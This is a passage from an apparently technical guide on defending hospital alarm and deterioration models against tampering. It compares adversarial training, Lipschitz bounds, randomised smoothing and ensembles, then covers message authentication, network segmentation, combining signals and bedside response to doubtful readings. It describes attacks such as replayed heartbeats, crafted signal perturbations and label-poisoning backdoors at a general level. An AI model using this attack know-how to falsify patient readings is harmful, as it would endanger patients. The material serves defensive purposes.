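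Another option is to wait for several flags in a row. If false flags were independent, four in a row would occur only about once every nine days per bed. In practice they would occur more often, because the windows overlap and a loose lead can disturb the signal for minutes. Waiting for four flags also misses short attacks, since a two-second replay touches only two or three windows and cannot produce four flags by itself.

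*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), which concerns a different kind of ICU alert, recommends agreeing on an alert budget with staff before training a model. Its example is a 20-bed unit whose staff will accept two alerts a day. A tampering detector on those 20 beds would classify 345,600 windows of data a day. To stay within the budget, it could flag at most about one normal window in 173,000, even if every alert were false. The published tests of these detectors used false-alarm rates thousands of times higher and don't show how many attacks the detectors would catch at such a strict threshold.

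## Making the alarm model harder to fool

A tampering detector with few enough false alarms for a ward to tolerate will miss some altered readings, so the alarm model's response to those readings also matters. Researchers have tried training models on examples of attacks, limiting how much a change in the input can alter the output, averaging outputs over added noise, and combining several models. Almost all of this work concerns ECG or EEG classifiers, not bedside alarms or deterioration models.

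### Training on attacks

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes adversarial training as one search inside another. The inner search finds the change to each training example that raises the loss *L* most, within the limits set for the attacker. The outer search adjusts the network's weights *θ* to lower the loss on those altered examples. If no sample may move by more than *e*, the aim is

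min over *θ* of the average of [ max over |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e* of *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*; *θ*) ],

where *x* is a tracing, *y* its correct label and *d* the change. In practice, a program attacks a batch of tracings, adjusts the weights slightly so that the network labels the altered tracings better, and moves on to the next batch. It has to keep attacking throughout training because each adjustment changes which alterations work best.

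When the inner search uses a ten-step attack, each weight update takes about 11 times the usual computation, because it requires ten extra forward and backward passes through the network. In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang limited this extra computation by training each network normally for about six hours and adding only two hours of adversarial training.

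Researchers trained groups of three networks and attacked all three at once. On single-lead ECGs, adversarial training raised accuracy under a strong attack from 2.81% to 53.34% and lowered accuracy on unaltered tracings by only half a percentage point. On 12-lead ECGs, it lowered accuracy on unaltered tracings from 80.28% to 58.37%, and raised accuracy under an attack of the size used in training only from 33.02% to 40.38%. Adversarial training would raise overall accuracy on 12-lead ECGs only if more than about three quarters of all tracings were under attack.

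Training a model on manipulated 12-lead tracings does not always make it worse at reading unaltered ones. When Jia and Liao trained a network on smooth attacks for the *CPR* study, its F1 score on unaltered 12-lead tracings was 0.795, compared with 0.796 without that training. Buyers need the equivalent figures for the product they are considering.

Training on one kind of attack may not protect against another. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao report that a network trained on projected gradient descent scored 90.2% for robustness against their heart-attack pattern. A network trained on the pattern scored 2.98% against projected gradient descent, slightly worse than the 4.1% scored by a network with no adversarial training. They recommend training on both, which gave 71.2% accuracy on unaltered tracings.

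Training on that pattern could also teach the network to ignore a real sign of a heart attack, because the pattern imitates one. Adversarial training relies on the correct label staying the same after the change, which is harder to guarantee here. Jia and Liao suggest that the network learns to tell the forged sign from the real one, but an overall accuracy of 71.2% doesn't show whether it still detects real heart attacks.

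Adversarial training can also help when there is no attacker. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) used it to detect a weakly pumping left ventricle from ECGs recorded at a US children's hospital, with 124,265 for training and 54,230 for testing. To keep the altered ECGs realistic, their program changed a compressed description of each one and rebuilt the tracing from it. In each round of training, it attacked only the 30% of examples the network was least certain about, to focus training on the network's weakest areas. Attacking every example gave slightly worse results in a comparison on patients with pacemakers.

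The method made little difference with all the training data, but with a tenth of the data it brought the AUROC to within 0.03 of the full-data result. The gain was largest for patients with pacemakers, whose recordings made up about 2% of the ECGs. For severe weakness in this group, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.69 for ordinary training on all the data. Yang and colleagues tested only genuine ECGs, so their results don't show whether the method resists tampering. "Robust" in their title means better performance with scarce data.

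### Limiting how far the output can move

A Lipschitz constraint limits how much a model's output can change when its input changes. A model has Lipschitz constant *K* if, for any two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂,

|*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)| ≤ *K* × the distance between *x*₁ and *x*₂.

The linear ECG classifier has 1,250 weights of 0.01, so *K* is 12.5 if "distance" means the largest change to any one sample. Changes of up to 0.05 millivolts per sample can then raise the score by at most 12.5 × 0.05 = 0.625. A tracing that scores 0.1 is 0.4 below the alarm limit of 0.5, so *K* would have to be below 8 to guarantee that the attack fails.

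Halving the weights would not help. *K* would fall to 6.25, but every patient's score and the limit needed to detect the same patients would also halve. The gap would shrink to 0.2, while the attack could still raise the score by 0.31. A Lipschitz constraint is useful only if the model also learns to keep the scores of sick and healthy patients far apart relative to *K*.

Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, built such a constraint into the final layers of a network. Each unit there compares its inputs with a stored pattern *w* and outputs the largest difference plus a constant *b*:

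max |*x*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ| + *b*.

If no input changes by more than *e*, the output can't either, so *K* is 1 however many of these layers are stacked. But the earlier layers, which turn the ECG into features, have no such limit. They may amplify a tiny change in the tracing before it reaches the constrained layers, so the design gives no guarantee for the network as a whole.

Chen and colleagues also used adversarial training, with changes of up to 0.1 on the scale of their processed data. They tested the network's robustness by attacking it with altered heartbeats from the MIT-BIH collection. Projected gradient descent attacks reduced accuracy from 92.44% to 85.26% at size 0.1, 53.28% at 0.2 and 23.24% at 0.3. Random guessing among the five balanced classes would be 20% accurate. The network resisted smooth attacks much better, with 78.17% accuracy at size 0.3.

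The abstract instead reports a robustness score of 91.03%, defined as accuracy on unaltered data multiplied by average accuracy across attack sizes up to 0.3. Calculating the score this way from the accuracies above and those for smaller attacks gives about 61%, so the individual accuracies are a safer guide to the model's robustness.

The results on 12-lead ECGs also suggest that some of the attacks were not working properly. Projected gradient descent at size 0.01 left accuracy unchanged at 84.89%, while another attack that repeatedly follows the gradient, with the same size limit, reduced it to 61.33%. Under the largest smooth attack, accuracy rose to 86.44%. The network's gradients may have steered the failed attacks in the wrong direction. Wiedeman and Wang note that early defences which obscured the gradient stopped only weak attackers. An assessor should therefore give most weight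 to the strongest attack tried.

### A certificate that passes while the model fails

Limiting how far a model's output can move does not guarantee the right answer. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested models that use EEGs to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. Bindra trained a small network for each of nine people, calculated an upper limit on *K*, and checked that the output never moved further than *K* allowed. The check passed for all nine people at every attack size. Yet at a moderate size, projected gradient descent lowered average accuracy from 59.4% to about 34%. At the largest size, accuracy was about 3%.

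These results are compatible. Suppose the correct answer leads the next by 2 points and the limit allows scores to move by 50. An attack that moves the scores by 3 points can pass the check and still change the answer. Guaranteeing the answer requires a lead of more than about √2 × *K* × *e*, where *e* is now the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Bindra also applied this stricter test, which gave no false assurance because no example passed it at any attack size above zero.

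The calculated *K* was too high to be useful because Bindra multiplied separate limits for each layer. If each of five layers can at most triple a change, the product is 243, even if no single change could be tripled by all five. Bindra acknowledges that this makes the bound loose and proposes tighter estimates based on inputs close to real data. In Bindra's tests, no test case had an answer that was both correct and guaranteed. A vendor offering a Lipschitz certificate should be able to state what share of test cases meets both conditions, and for what size of change.

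### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing guarantees that a small enough change to a tracing won't alter the answer, and it works with almost any network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the first tight analysis of the method. A program makes many copies of a tracing, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small deliberate change has little effect because the noisy copies of the altered tracing look much like those of the original.

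No change shorter than the radius *R* can alter the smoothed answer, where

*R* = (*s*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

*s* is the standard deviation of the noise. *p*A is a cautiously low estimate of the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common answer, and *p*B is a cautiously high estimate for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28. The length of a change is √(*d*₁² + … + *d*ₙ²).

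With *s* = 0.1 millivolts, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, *R* is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.128 millivolts. If the change is spread evenly over the 1,250 samples in five seconds of ECG, each sample can change by up to 0.128 ÷ √1,250, or about 0.0036 millivolts. The attack on the linear classifier used changes 14 times as large.

The guarantee therefore does not cover replay. If a replayed heartbeat arrives slightly early, a sample at the peak of a 1-millivolt spike may fall to zero while another rises from zero to 1 millivolt. Those two samples alone give the change a Euclidean length of 1.41 millivolts, 11 times the guarantee's radius.

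Adding more noise increases the certified radius *R* but also hides the signal. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in anomaly detectors. On one dataset, quadrupling the noise raised the average radius from 0.083 to 0.456 but lowered the F1 score from 0.624 to 0.315.

Smoothing also takes time. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of each input, and Jia and Liao consider the delay unsuitable for live monitoring. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a computer can process the copies in parallel, so the delay depends partly on the hardware a hospital will pay for. The estimates behind a certificate can also be wrong, and Liu and colleagues allowed up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of this. For a bed with 17,280 decisions a day, that would permit about 17 invalid certificates a day.

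More seriously, a certificate can be valid for a wrong answer. It shows that nearby inputs receive the same answer, but not that the answer is correct or that the input hasn't already been altered. A classifier that calls every tracing normal would get a certificate for each one. A good classifier would also get one if it received a clean recording of last night's heartbeat while the patient's heart was stopping. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing which changes are too small to work, so only trusted users should see the certificates.

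Liu and colleagues tried to handle time shifts by measuring distance with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one signal to line it up with another before comparing them. Two identical heartbeats a few samples apart can then count as close. They tested the defence against attacks designed around this distance. On one dataset, the attack cut an undefended detector's F1 score from 0.682 to 0.084. Under attack, the score was 0.761 with ordinary smoothing and 0.948 with the new method.

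However, those attacks were larger than the average certified radius, so the high scores are mostly measured rather than guaranteed. The datasets were general benchmarks, including spacecraft data, and the method may work poorly on ECGs. Its formula gives a radius above zero only if the ordinary radius is larger than the signal's variation within the permitted time shift. Liu and colleagues allowed shifts of four samples. At 250 samples a second, the steep side of a heartbeat changes by much more than 0.128 millivolts in that time, so the ECG in the example above would get a radius of zero. The method might work better on a slowly changing signal, such as temperature.

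### Separating the heartbeat from its background

*CPR*, published by Jia and Liao in December 2025, tries to make a network ignore parts of the ECG that should not affect the diagnosis. A mask marks the waves of each heartbeat. One part of the network learns to describe the area inside the mask, and another describes the background. During training, the program swaps backgrounds between tracings and penalises the network if its description of the heartbeat changes. It also penalises differences between the descriptions of an original tracing and its attacked version.

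The table shows F1 scores on the public PTB-XL collection for the main methods that Jia and Liao compared.

| Method | Unaltered tracings | Smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Denoising (CardioDefense) | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on smooth attacks | 0.795 | 0.712 |

CPR's score of 0.632 was measured under one kind of attack. CPR has no certified radius, although according to the abstract it "matches the certified robustness of Randomized Smoothing". Its mathematical proof relies on a linear approximation of the network and covers only changes outside the mask, so it doesn't cover attacks that change the heartbeat itself.

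CPR's main advantage over smoothing is speed, because it processes each tracing only once. An adversarially trained network also needs only one pass, and it did better in this test. However, it had been trained on the same kind of attack used in the test, so its lead might shrink against an unfamiliar one. In a separate comparison, the full CPR method scored 0.613 under attack and a simpler version that only separated heartbeat from background scored 0.608, so the additional penalties may contribute little. Denoising the signal made the network easier to fool than leaving the signal alone.

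### Several models instead of one

An ensemble combines the answers of several models that read the same signal. If each of three models is fooled with probability *p*, independently of the others, an attack fools the majority with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If three models fail independently and each is fooled 30% of the time, a majority vote is fooled 21.6% of the time. If each is fooled 74% of the time, the success rate Han and colleagues reported for their smooth attack, the vote is fooled about 83% of the time. Voting helps only if each model resists more than half of the attacks. It changes nothing if all three models fail on the same tracings, and models trained for the same task often share weaknesses.

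Wiedeman and Wang tried to reduce these shared failures. They trained three networks in turn and penalised each new one if a linear formula could predict its internal features from those of the earlier networks. This decorrelation added about ten minutes to six hours of training. In another version, they also gave the networks different frequency bands of the ECG. The ensemble averaged the networks' probabilities instead of counting votes. The table gives its accuracy on single-lead ECGs under projected gradient descent attacks, with attack sizes in the units of the data.

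| Ensemble of three networks | Unaltered | Attack size 10 | Attack size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.82% | 66.82% | 2.81% |
| Decorrelated | 84.41% | 68.23% | 15.12% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.35% | 78.55% | 53.34% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.07% | 76.79% | 58.62% |

Decorrelation made little difference against the weaker attack and was much less effective than adversarial training against the stronger one. On 12-lead ECGs, decorrelation alone did not help, but combined with adversarial training, it raised accuracy from 21.75% to 33.96% under an attack twice the size used in training.

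Even the ordinary ensemble appeared much safer than a single network. Wiedeman and Wang contrast its 33.18% error rate under attack with the 74% success rate of attacks on one network. But the 33.18% matches their result for projected gradient descent, and the ensemble's error rate under the smooth attack that Han and colleagues used was 31.07%. About 16 percentage points of either error rate are errors that the ensemble made without an attack, while the 74% covers only tracings that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

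The improvement probably comes from the attacker having to fool three networks at once with one pattern. Independent voting can't explain it, because that would have raised the attack's 74% success rate. The attack also had only 20 steps and targeted the networks in turn, so each network faced about seven. A longer attack might have succeeded more often.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also serve as a warning. With decorrelation and separate frequency bands, the ensemble was much better at flagging when it might be wrong, though no more accurate under small attacks. A clinician could review uncertain tracings from a finite recording later, but a bedside alarm has to respond immediately. If it sounds whenever the networks disagree, it adds false alarms, and if it stays silent, an attacker can suppress an alarm by causing disagreement.

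### Attacks that remain

| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Attacks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Changes similar in kind and size to those in training | Larger or unfamiliar changes |
| Lipschitz constraint on the whole model | Any change too small to overcome the model's margin | Most changes, if the calculated limit is loose |
| Randomised smoothing | Any change shorter than *R* | Time shifts and visible changes |
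| CPR | Mainly changes between the waves of the heartbeat | Many changes to the waves themselves |
| Ensemble | Changes tuned to one model | Weaknesses that the models share |

These defences help most against an attacker who has to keep the tracing close to the patient's own. They don't stop an attacker who can replace the signal, for example with a recording of a healthy heartbeat. A healthy patient's monitor would produce the same tracing, so a model that raised an alarm for the recording would also raise alarms for healthy patients. Training can't fix this, because the recording contains no information about the patient's present condition.

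False values fed to a deterioration model raise a similar difficulty. Suppose an attacker reports a breathing rate of 20 instead of 25. With noise of 2 breaths a minute and the same probabilities as before, smoothing gives a radius of about 2.6 breaths, too small to cover the change. A radius above 5 would cover it, but the model would then have to give the same answer for 20 and 25 whenever the other readings were unchanged. Those rates differ by 3 points on the NEWS2 chart, and the difference may be the first sign that a patient is getting worse. The model can safely ignore a change of a few tenths of a breath, but an attacker has no reason to make such a small change if a larger one still looks plausible.

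Some attacks don't alter the current reading. The reordering attack in *ConformalShift* left the chosen heartbeat intact, so the distance between its original and altered versions was zero, which is within any radius. Backdoors are also a problem, because adversarial training treats the training labels as correct. If someone has added a trigger and a false label to some of the records, the outer search will fit the network to the false label as closely as to the true ones.

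## Securing the data source and planning the response

An alarm model can't distinguish a replayed heartbeat signal from a live one, but the monitor can attach proof of its identity and of when it sent the message. This protects data sent over the network but not the sensor itself, so a hospital also needs safe rules for combining signals and a plan for responding to readings that staff have reason to doubt.

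### Proving where a reading came from

Suppose a monitor sends an oxygen saturation of 84% and an attacker on the network wants the central station to receive 96%. If the monitor and the central station share a secret key *k*, the monitor can calculate a short code, called a tag, from the key and the whole message:

tag = MAC(*k*, device name, message number, reading).

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag calculated from a message and a secret key. The central station recalculates the tag with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the two tags differ. An attacker can change a reading from 84 to 96 but can't calculate the matching tag without the key. A random guess at a 128-bit tag would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

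A cyclic redundancy check, a common error-detecting code, does not protect against deliberate tampering. It catches bits that electrical noise has flipped, but it uses no key, so an attacker can alter a message and calculate a matching check value. In its February 2026 cybersecurity guidance, the FDA tells manufacturers not to rely on these checks for security.

Encryption hides the reading from anyone without the key, which makes it harder to record a patient's heartbeat for later use. But encryption alone doesn't show whether someone has changed the message. With some ciphers, flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted reading, so an attacker can alter a value without reading it. TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, encrypts messages and also authenticates them, so the receiver can detect changes.

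Hospitals do not always use the available protection. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* reports on 3,627 medical-imaging servers that were open to the public internet in late 2025. Only about five of them (0.14%) used TLS encryption. This figure is a poor guide to patient monitors because the servers held scans rather than vital signs, and servers left open to the internet are probably among the worst protected.

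A tag alone doesn't stop replay, because a message recorded last night came from the real monitor and its tag is still valid. The central station therefore has to check the message number too. Once it has accepted message 5,000, it rejects anything numbered 5,000 or lower, and an attacker can't renumber an old message without invalidating its tag. Numbering may start again when a monitor restarts, so the devices also need a new key for each session, which makes the tags on messages from earlier sessions invalid. They can derive this key using nonces, random numbers that they use only once.

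An attacker could still hold back genuine messages and release them in order five minutes late, with every tag and number correct. To limit the delay, the central station can send a nonce every ten seconds and require the monitor to include the latest one in each message. No accepted reading can then be much more than ten seconds old, and the check doesn't depend on hospital clocks, which are often wrong.

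The FDA recommends anti-replay measures for critical communications and gives potentially harmful commands as its example. A buyer should ask whether a product also applies them to readings. A monitor could reject a replayed command and still send heart rates that anyone on the network could replay.

Each key must also belong to the right device. A certificate is a digital document that ties a device's identity to a key. In mutual authentication, the monitor and the central station check each other's certificates before they exchange data. IHE, an organisation that writes specifications for sharing health data, recommends in *Authenticate Node* that certificates last no more than two years. A monitor in service for 15 years would need at least seven renewals, and missing one could disconnect a working monitor from the central station.

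The same specification permits 1,024-bit RSA keys, which the US standards agency NIST no longer allows for this purpose. The FDA tells manufacturers not to use methods that such standards have disallowed, so a device could conform to the IHE specification and still have keys that are too weak.

Every monitor needs its own key. If a whole product line shared one key, an attacker who bought a used monitor, as McAfee's researchers did on eBay, might be able to forge messages from every hospital using that product line.

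### What a valid tag does not prove

Authentication schemes verify what the FDA calls "data integrity" but not "data validity". When Foo Kune and colleagues made an ECG machine report 66 beats a minute during simulated fibrillation, the interference entered the signal before the machine had produced a reading that could be authenticated. An authentication tag would have confirmed that the machine sent the reading, but not that the reading was correct.

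An attacker who controls a monitor's software can use the monitor's key to authenticate any reading. Manufacturers can make this harder by designing monitors to install only updates with a valid digital signature, a check that the Contec monitors lacked. A certificate identifies only the monitor, so if staff move it to another bed without updating the patient's name, it will send authentic readings to the wrong record.

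Finally, an attacker can block messages. Cryptography can't prevent this, but missing message numbers reveal the gap, and the central station can sound a technical alarm when a monitor's messages stop arriving. Authentication therefore replaces a believable false reading with a visible loss of signal. This is still dangerous, but the alarm gives staff a reason to go to the bedside.

### Communication standards

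Version 2 of the HL7 message format leaves message security to the sending and receiving systems. According to HL7's wiki, version 2.9 gives little guidance on authentication and specifies no encryption method. It also has no messages for tracking corrections, so a deterioration model may receive an altered breathing rate with no sign that the value has changed.

A hospital can send these messages over TLS, but TLS protects one connection at a time. If a reading passes from a monitor through a gateway to the patient record, the gateway decrypts it and encrypts it again, and anyone who controls the gateway can change the reading in between. For the record system to detect such a change, the monitor would have to attach a digital signature that stays with the reading until it reaches the record. A signature suits this better than a shared key because the record system can check a signature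 without being able to forge one.

Service-oriented Device Connectivity (SDC) is a newer family of standards for bedside and operating-room equipment. It lets devices from different manufacturers find one another on the network and exchange data after authorisation, as *Integration of a surgical robotic arm to the connected operating room* describes. A related standard from ISO/IEEE (2022) defines baseline security measures for personal and bedside devices. However, ISO/IEEE (2024) cautions that using the SDC protocol is not enough to show that a combination of devices is safe, effective and secure.

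The alarm part of SDC has taken longer than the rest. In *Integrating machine-readable user interface requirements into open networked operating rooms*, Yilmaz, Stegemann and colleagues (2025) report that the requirements for sharing measurements were finished, but those for alerts and external control were still proposals. IHE released its latest SDC profiles for trial implementation in November 2025 (Monico, *IHE Devices Technical Framework Supplement Published for Trial Implementation*). For 2026, IHE-Europe planned a "dry run" of tests for the profiles on trust and reporting. A vendor that advertises SDC should be able to say which parts its product uses and whether they cover alarms.

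Another feature to look for is confirmation that an alarm was delivered. Slides by the manufacturer B. Braun, published by the French trade association Snitem (2025), summarise the categories in the alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8. A distributed information system collects and transmits data, a distributed alarm system notifies staff immediately, and a confirmed distributed alarm system also confirms the alarm. If the confirmation is authenticated, a bedside monitor can detect that its alarm has not reached anyone and sound louder or alert someone else.

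Regulators can demand better security in new products. FDA guidance describes a hypothetical case in which alarm software for a central station lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. The FDA would probably refuse clearance if the manufacturer's evidence were inadequate. The guidance is not binding, but US law requires makers of connected devices to plan for security updates.

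### Older equipment and separate networks

Better standards don't change the monitors already on the wards. The computer scientist Evangelos Markatos told Zorz (2026), in *Slow security in a hospital doesn't stop attackers, it stops doctors*, that hospital equipment can stay in use for 15 or 20 years and that updating it may disrupt care or void its safety certification. Hodson adds that security teams often lack the resources to install every update and that clinical staff delay updates for fear of disruption. The same announcement reports that 53% of hospital equipment has critical vulnerabilities. It also describes a Siemens Healthineers project that will simulate hospital work to find which equipment to update first and when, but the project is at too early a stage to show that it will reduce the delays.

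If a hospital can't update a monitor, it can restrict what the monitor communicates with. Markatos recommends separating networks, using firewalls and watching traffic without sending anything to the device. In Zorz's *Yes, but securely* (2026), Rocco Saviano, who directs digital transformation at an Italian cancer institute, describes a finer division called microsegmentation, in which each system can communicate only with the systems it needs. A monitor might be able to reach only its central station and one gateway, so an attacker who took over an office computer could not connect to the monitor. The hospital can also isolate one compromised part of the network and keep the rest running.

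CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* recommends putting medical devices on a separate network with few privileges. It also reminds hospitals to analyse the impact of a defence before deploying it. A badly written firewall rule, for example, could block alarms.

Many hospitals seem to fall short of this separation. *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Claroty found 14,624 game consoles in hospitals, mostly children's hospitals, and that 13,939 of them (95%) were on production networks rather than guest networks. The count doesn't show how many consoles could reach a patient monitor, since a production network may itself be divided. *Hospital security compromised by social engineering and poor network practices* (SC Media, 2026) gives more direct evidence, though from a single security tester,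 Dahvid Schloss, who found that critical devices, including MRI machines, often shared a network with guest Wi-Fi. Schloss also talked his way past a nurse into a restricted records room by posing as a new employee, so a hospital shouldn't assume that outsiders can't reach a bedside or a network socket.

Separating the monitoring network reduces the number of people who can attempt an attack, but it doesn't stop someone who is already on that network. Hospitals that can't add authentication to old monitors therefore have to rely more on staff checking readings against the patient's condition.

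### Combining signals

A second signal can reveal a false reading at the sensor, where authentication can't help. The rule for combining the signals determines whether it protects the patient or gives the attacker another way to silence the alarm. Suppose each signal detects 90% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 10% of normal windows, independently of the others. If *s* is the sensitivity of one signal, the sensitivity of each rule is

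both of two: *s*²

either of two: 1 − (1 − *s*)²

two of three: 3*s*²(1 − *s*) + *s*³.

The same formulas give the false-alarm rates when *s* is 10%. The last two columns of the table show what happens if an attacker falsifies one signal.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False alarms | Sensitivity if one signal always looks normal | False alarms if one signal always shows an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
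| One signal | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Both of two | 81% | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| Either of two | 99% | 19% | 90% | 100% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 81% | 19% |

Requiring both signals gives the fewest false alarms, but it lets one false signal silence every alarm. This is the veto that Ugwuabonyi and Perkins measured. Accepting either signal prevents the veto but lets one false signal sound the alarm continuously. Requiring two of three signals is the only rule in the table that limits both kinds of harm. It fails if an attacker controls two signals, because two normal-looking signals outvote the true one. Someone who controls the monitor's software or network connection could falsify two signals.

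Real signals aren't independent. The toothbrushing patient's movement corrupted the ECG and the breathing signal together. Suppose half of each signal's false alarms come from movement that sets off every signal at once, in 5% of windows. In the other 95%, each signal then gives a false alarm at a rate of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%, to keep its total at 10%. The false-alarm rate for both of two becomes

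0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%,

more than five times the 1% in the table. For two of three, it doubles from 2.8% to about 5.8%.

Shared failures can also hide emergencies. Suppose half of each signal's misses come from a common cause, such as a noisy connection, that affects all the signals at once. The sensitivity of accepting either of two signals then falls from 99% to about 94.7%, and the sensitivity of requiring two of three falls from 97.2% to 94.2%. A hospital should therefore measure how often its signals fail together before relying on calculations that assume independence. Where it can, it should also choose signals with different sensors and different causes of error, such as an arterial pressure line and an ECG rather than two ECG leads.

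### Why a tampering flag should not silence an alarm

The measured error rates are a strong reason not to suppress an alarm when a detector flags the readings behind it. The detectors that Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested flagged between 20% and 71% of genuine cardiac events. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of emergencies and a detector flags 20% to 71% of those. If each flag silenced the alarm, the alarm would catch only 26% to 72% of emergencies.

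Silencing alarms when a detector flags tampering would also help attackers. The detectors were best at finding crude, out-of-range changes, so an attacker could suppress a real alarm by making the signal look tampered with. A more sensitive detector would make this easier.

Tampering is also likely to be rare. Suppose it causes one alarm in 10,000, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Of all flagged alarms, about

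0.9 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) = 0.18%

would come from tampering. Most of the others would be ordinary false alarms, but some would be emergencies. Markatos made a similar point to Zorz: a bedside monitor that a security analyst sees as a compromised device may give a nurse the first warning that something is wrong.

Letting a forged alarm sound is also risky. In the simulation by Willing and colleagues, some nurses gave treatment that would have harmed a real patient. The alarm should still sound as usual, but adding a flag such as "Reading in doubt: check patient before treating" can reduce that risk. The check takes little time in a real emergency and may prevent a dangerous drug dose when the alarm is false.

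The FDA doesn't prohibit devices from changing their normal function during a security event, but it recommends that manufacturers weigh the benefits and risks first. The detection results make it very hard to justify silencing an alarm for a life-threatening condition.

### Responding to a doubtful reading

Staff should keep the clinical alarm on and go to the patient. If the patient is unresponsive or not breathing normally, staff should call for emergency help and investigate possible tampering later. If the patient seems well, the patient still needs an independent measurement, since a dangerous rhythm or low blood pressure may not be obvious.

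A doubtful reading needs an independent check, which another number from the same monitor cannot provide. To check heart rate, a nurse can feel the pulse and listen to the heart. The nurse should check blood pressure with a manual cuff, breathing rate by counting chest movements, and oxygen saturation with a separate oximeter or a blood sample. A second ECG machine should have its own electrodes and leads. If nearby equipment might be causing interference, staff should also move the patient or the machine, because the same interference could affect both ECGs.

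A disagreement between the monitor and the patient's pulse may itself be a sign of illness. In atrial fibrillation, some heartbeats are too weak to feel at the wrist, so the pulse can be slower than the true heart rate. If the monitor shows a regular rhythm but the patient has no pulse, staff should treat this as a cardiac arrest.

Once the patient is safe, staff can compare the displays with a heart rate that a nurse has confirmed, such as 48, to narrow down where the reading changed.

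| Bedside monitor | Central station | Patient record | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | Sensor or monitor's software |
| 48 | 80 | 48 | Central station or its connection |
| 48 | 48 | 80 | Gateway or record |

The comparison is only a starting point, because readings can differ without manipulation. Averaging and network delays can cause brief differences, and a monitor assigned to the wrong patient can also cause a mismatch. Staff should compare readings from the same time and check the patient's name on each display.

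Staff take these steps when they doubt a reading, but they may not doubt one that is falsely normal. Routine manual measurements provide some protection. A pulse check every four hours would expose a replayed heart rate after two hours on average, if the replay continued and the true rate was clearly different. Detection at that point could limit a slow deterioration but would come far too late for a cardiac arrest.

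Investigators will need evidence collected before anyone restarts or repairs the equipment. Staff can photograph the displays, note the time on each clock and save printouts, as long as this doesn't delay care. The security team should copy logs of logins, changed settings and unusual network traffic. The FDA recommends that devices also store security logs elsewhere, so that an attacker who controls a monitor can't simply erase them. Hospitals can report device problems to the FDA and suspected attacks to CISA, which compares reports from different places.

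If the network is in doubt but the monitor is sound, the hospital can take the monitor off the network and use it locally. The patient then needs someone close enough to hear the alarm. If the sensor or the monitor's software is in doubt, disconnecting the network doesn't make the readings trustworthy, so staff need another monitor or frequent measurements by hand. Security staff should not disconnect or restart a whole ward's monitors at once. The FDA gives the example of many bedside monitors restarting together, with too few staff to watch every patient in the meantime.

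A hospital should practise this change before an attack. Saviano told Zorz that a digital hospital needs tested procedures for working without its usual systems. Saviano also said that if nurses at the cancer institute couldn't open the treatment plan, they would not give chemotherapy from memory or unverified information. A hospital can run a simple test of its monitors by unplugging the network cable with a patient simulator attached and checking that every bedside alarm still sounds. Managers should also decide in advance who may disconnect a monitor and how many extra nurses the ward would need.

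### When security slows care

Security controls can delay treatment. Markatos warned that staff may bypass controls that slow urgent work, creating a greater risk than the controls prevent. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium told Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, that ward computers stay logged in for an entire shift for this reason. Hospitals also use "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a record in an emergency, with the decision reviewed afterwards.

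These are experts' accounts rather than measurements of delayed care, but they fit how hospitals behave. They are the strongest objection to controls that require a person to act. Monitors can check tags and message numbers automatically, without an extra login for the nurse. Acknowledging an alarm should not require a slow login either. Permanent changes to alarm limits warrant a stronger check, because an attacker at an unattended computer could use them to silence later alarms. A hospital could allow an urgent change immediately, record who made it and ask a second person to review it soon afterwards.

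Tampering warnings take up nurses' time. Even at 260 false warnings per bed per day, one-minute checks in a 20-bed unit would take about 87 hours of nursing time a day, which no ward could sustain.

One compromise is to show a flag alongside any alarm that is already sounding, which adds a check but no extra noise. Flags without an alarm could appear silently on the screen for staff to review on their next round, and trigger an audible warning only if they persisted. This would keep the workload manageable, but a brief attack that suppressed an alarm could still go unnoticed until someone next examined the patient.

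## Judging a claim that a system is robust

Vendors and researchers often support a claim of robustness with a single high score. A reviewer has to find out what produced that score, because a classifier can do well in a test by using clues that are unrelated to tampering and would be missing on a real ward.

### A perfect score from the wrong clue

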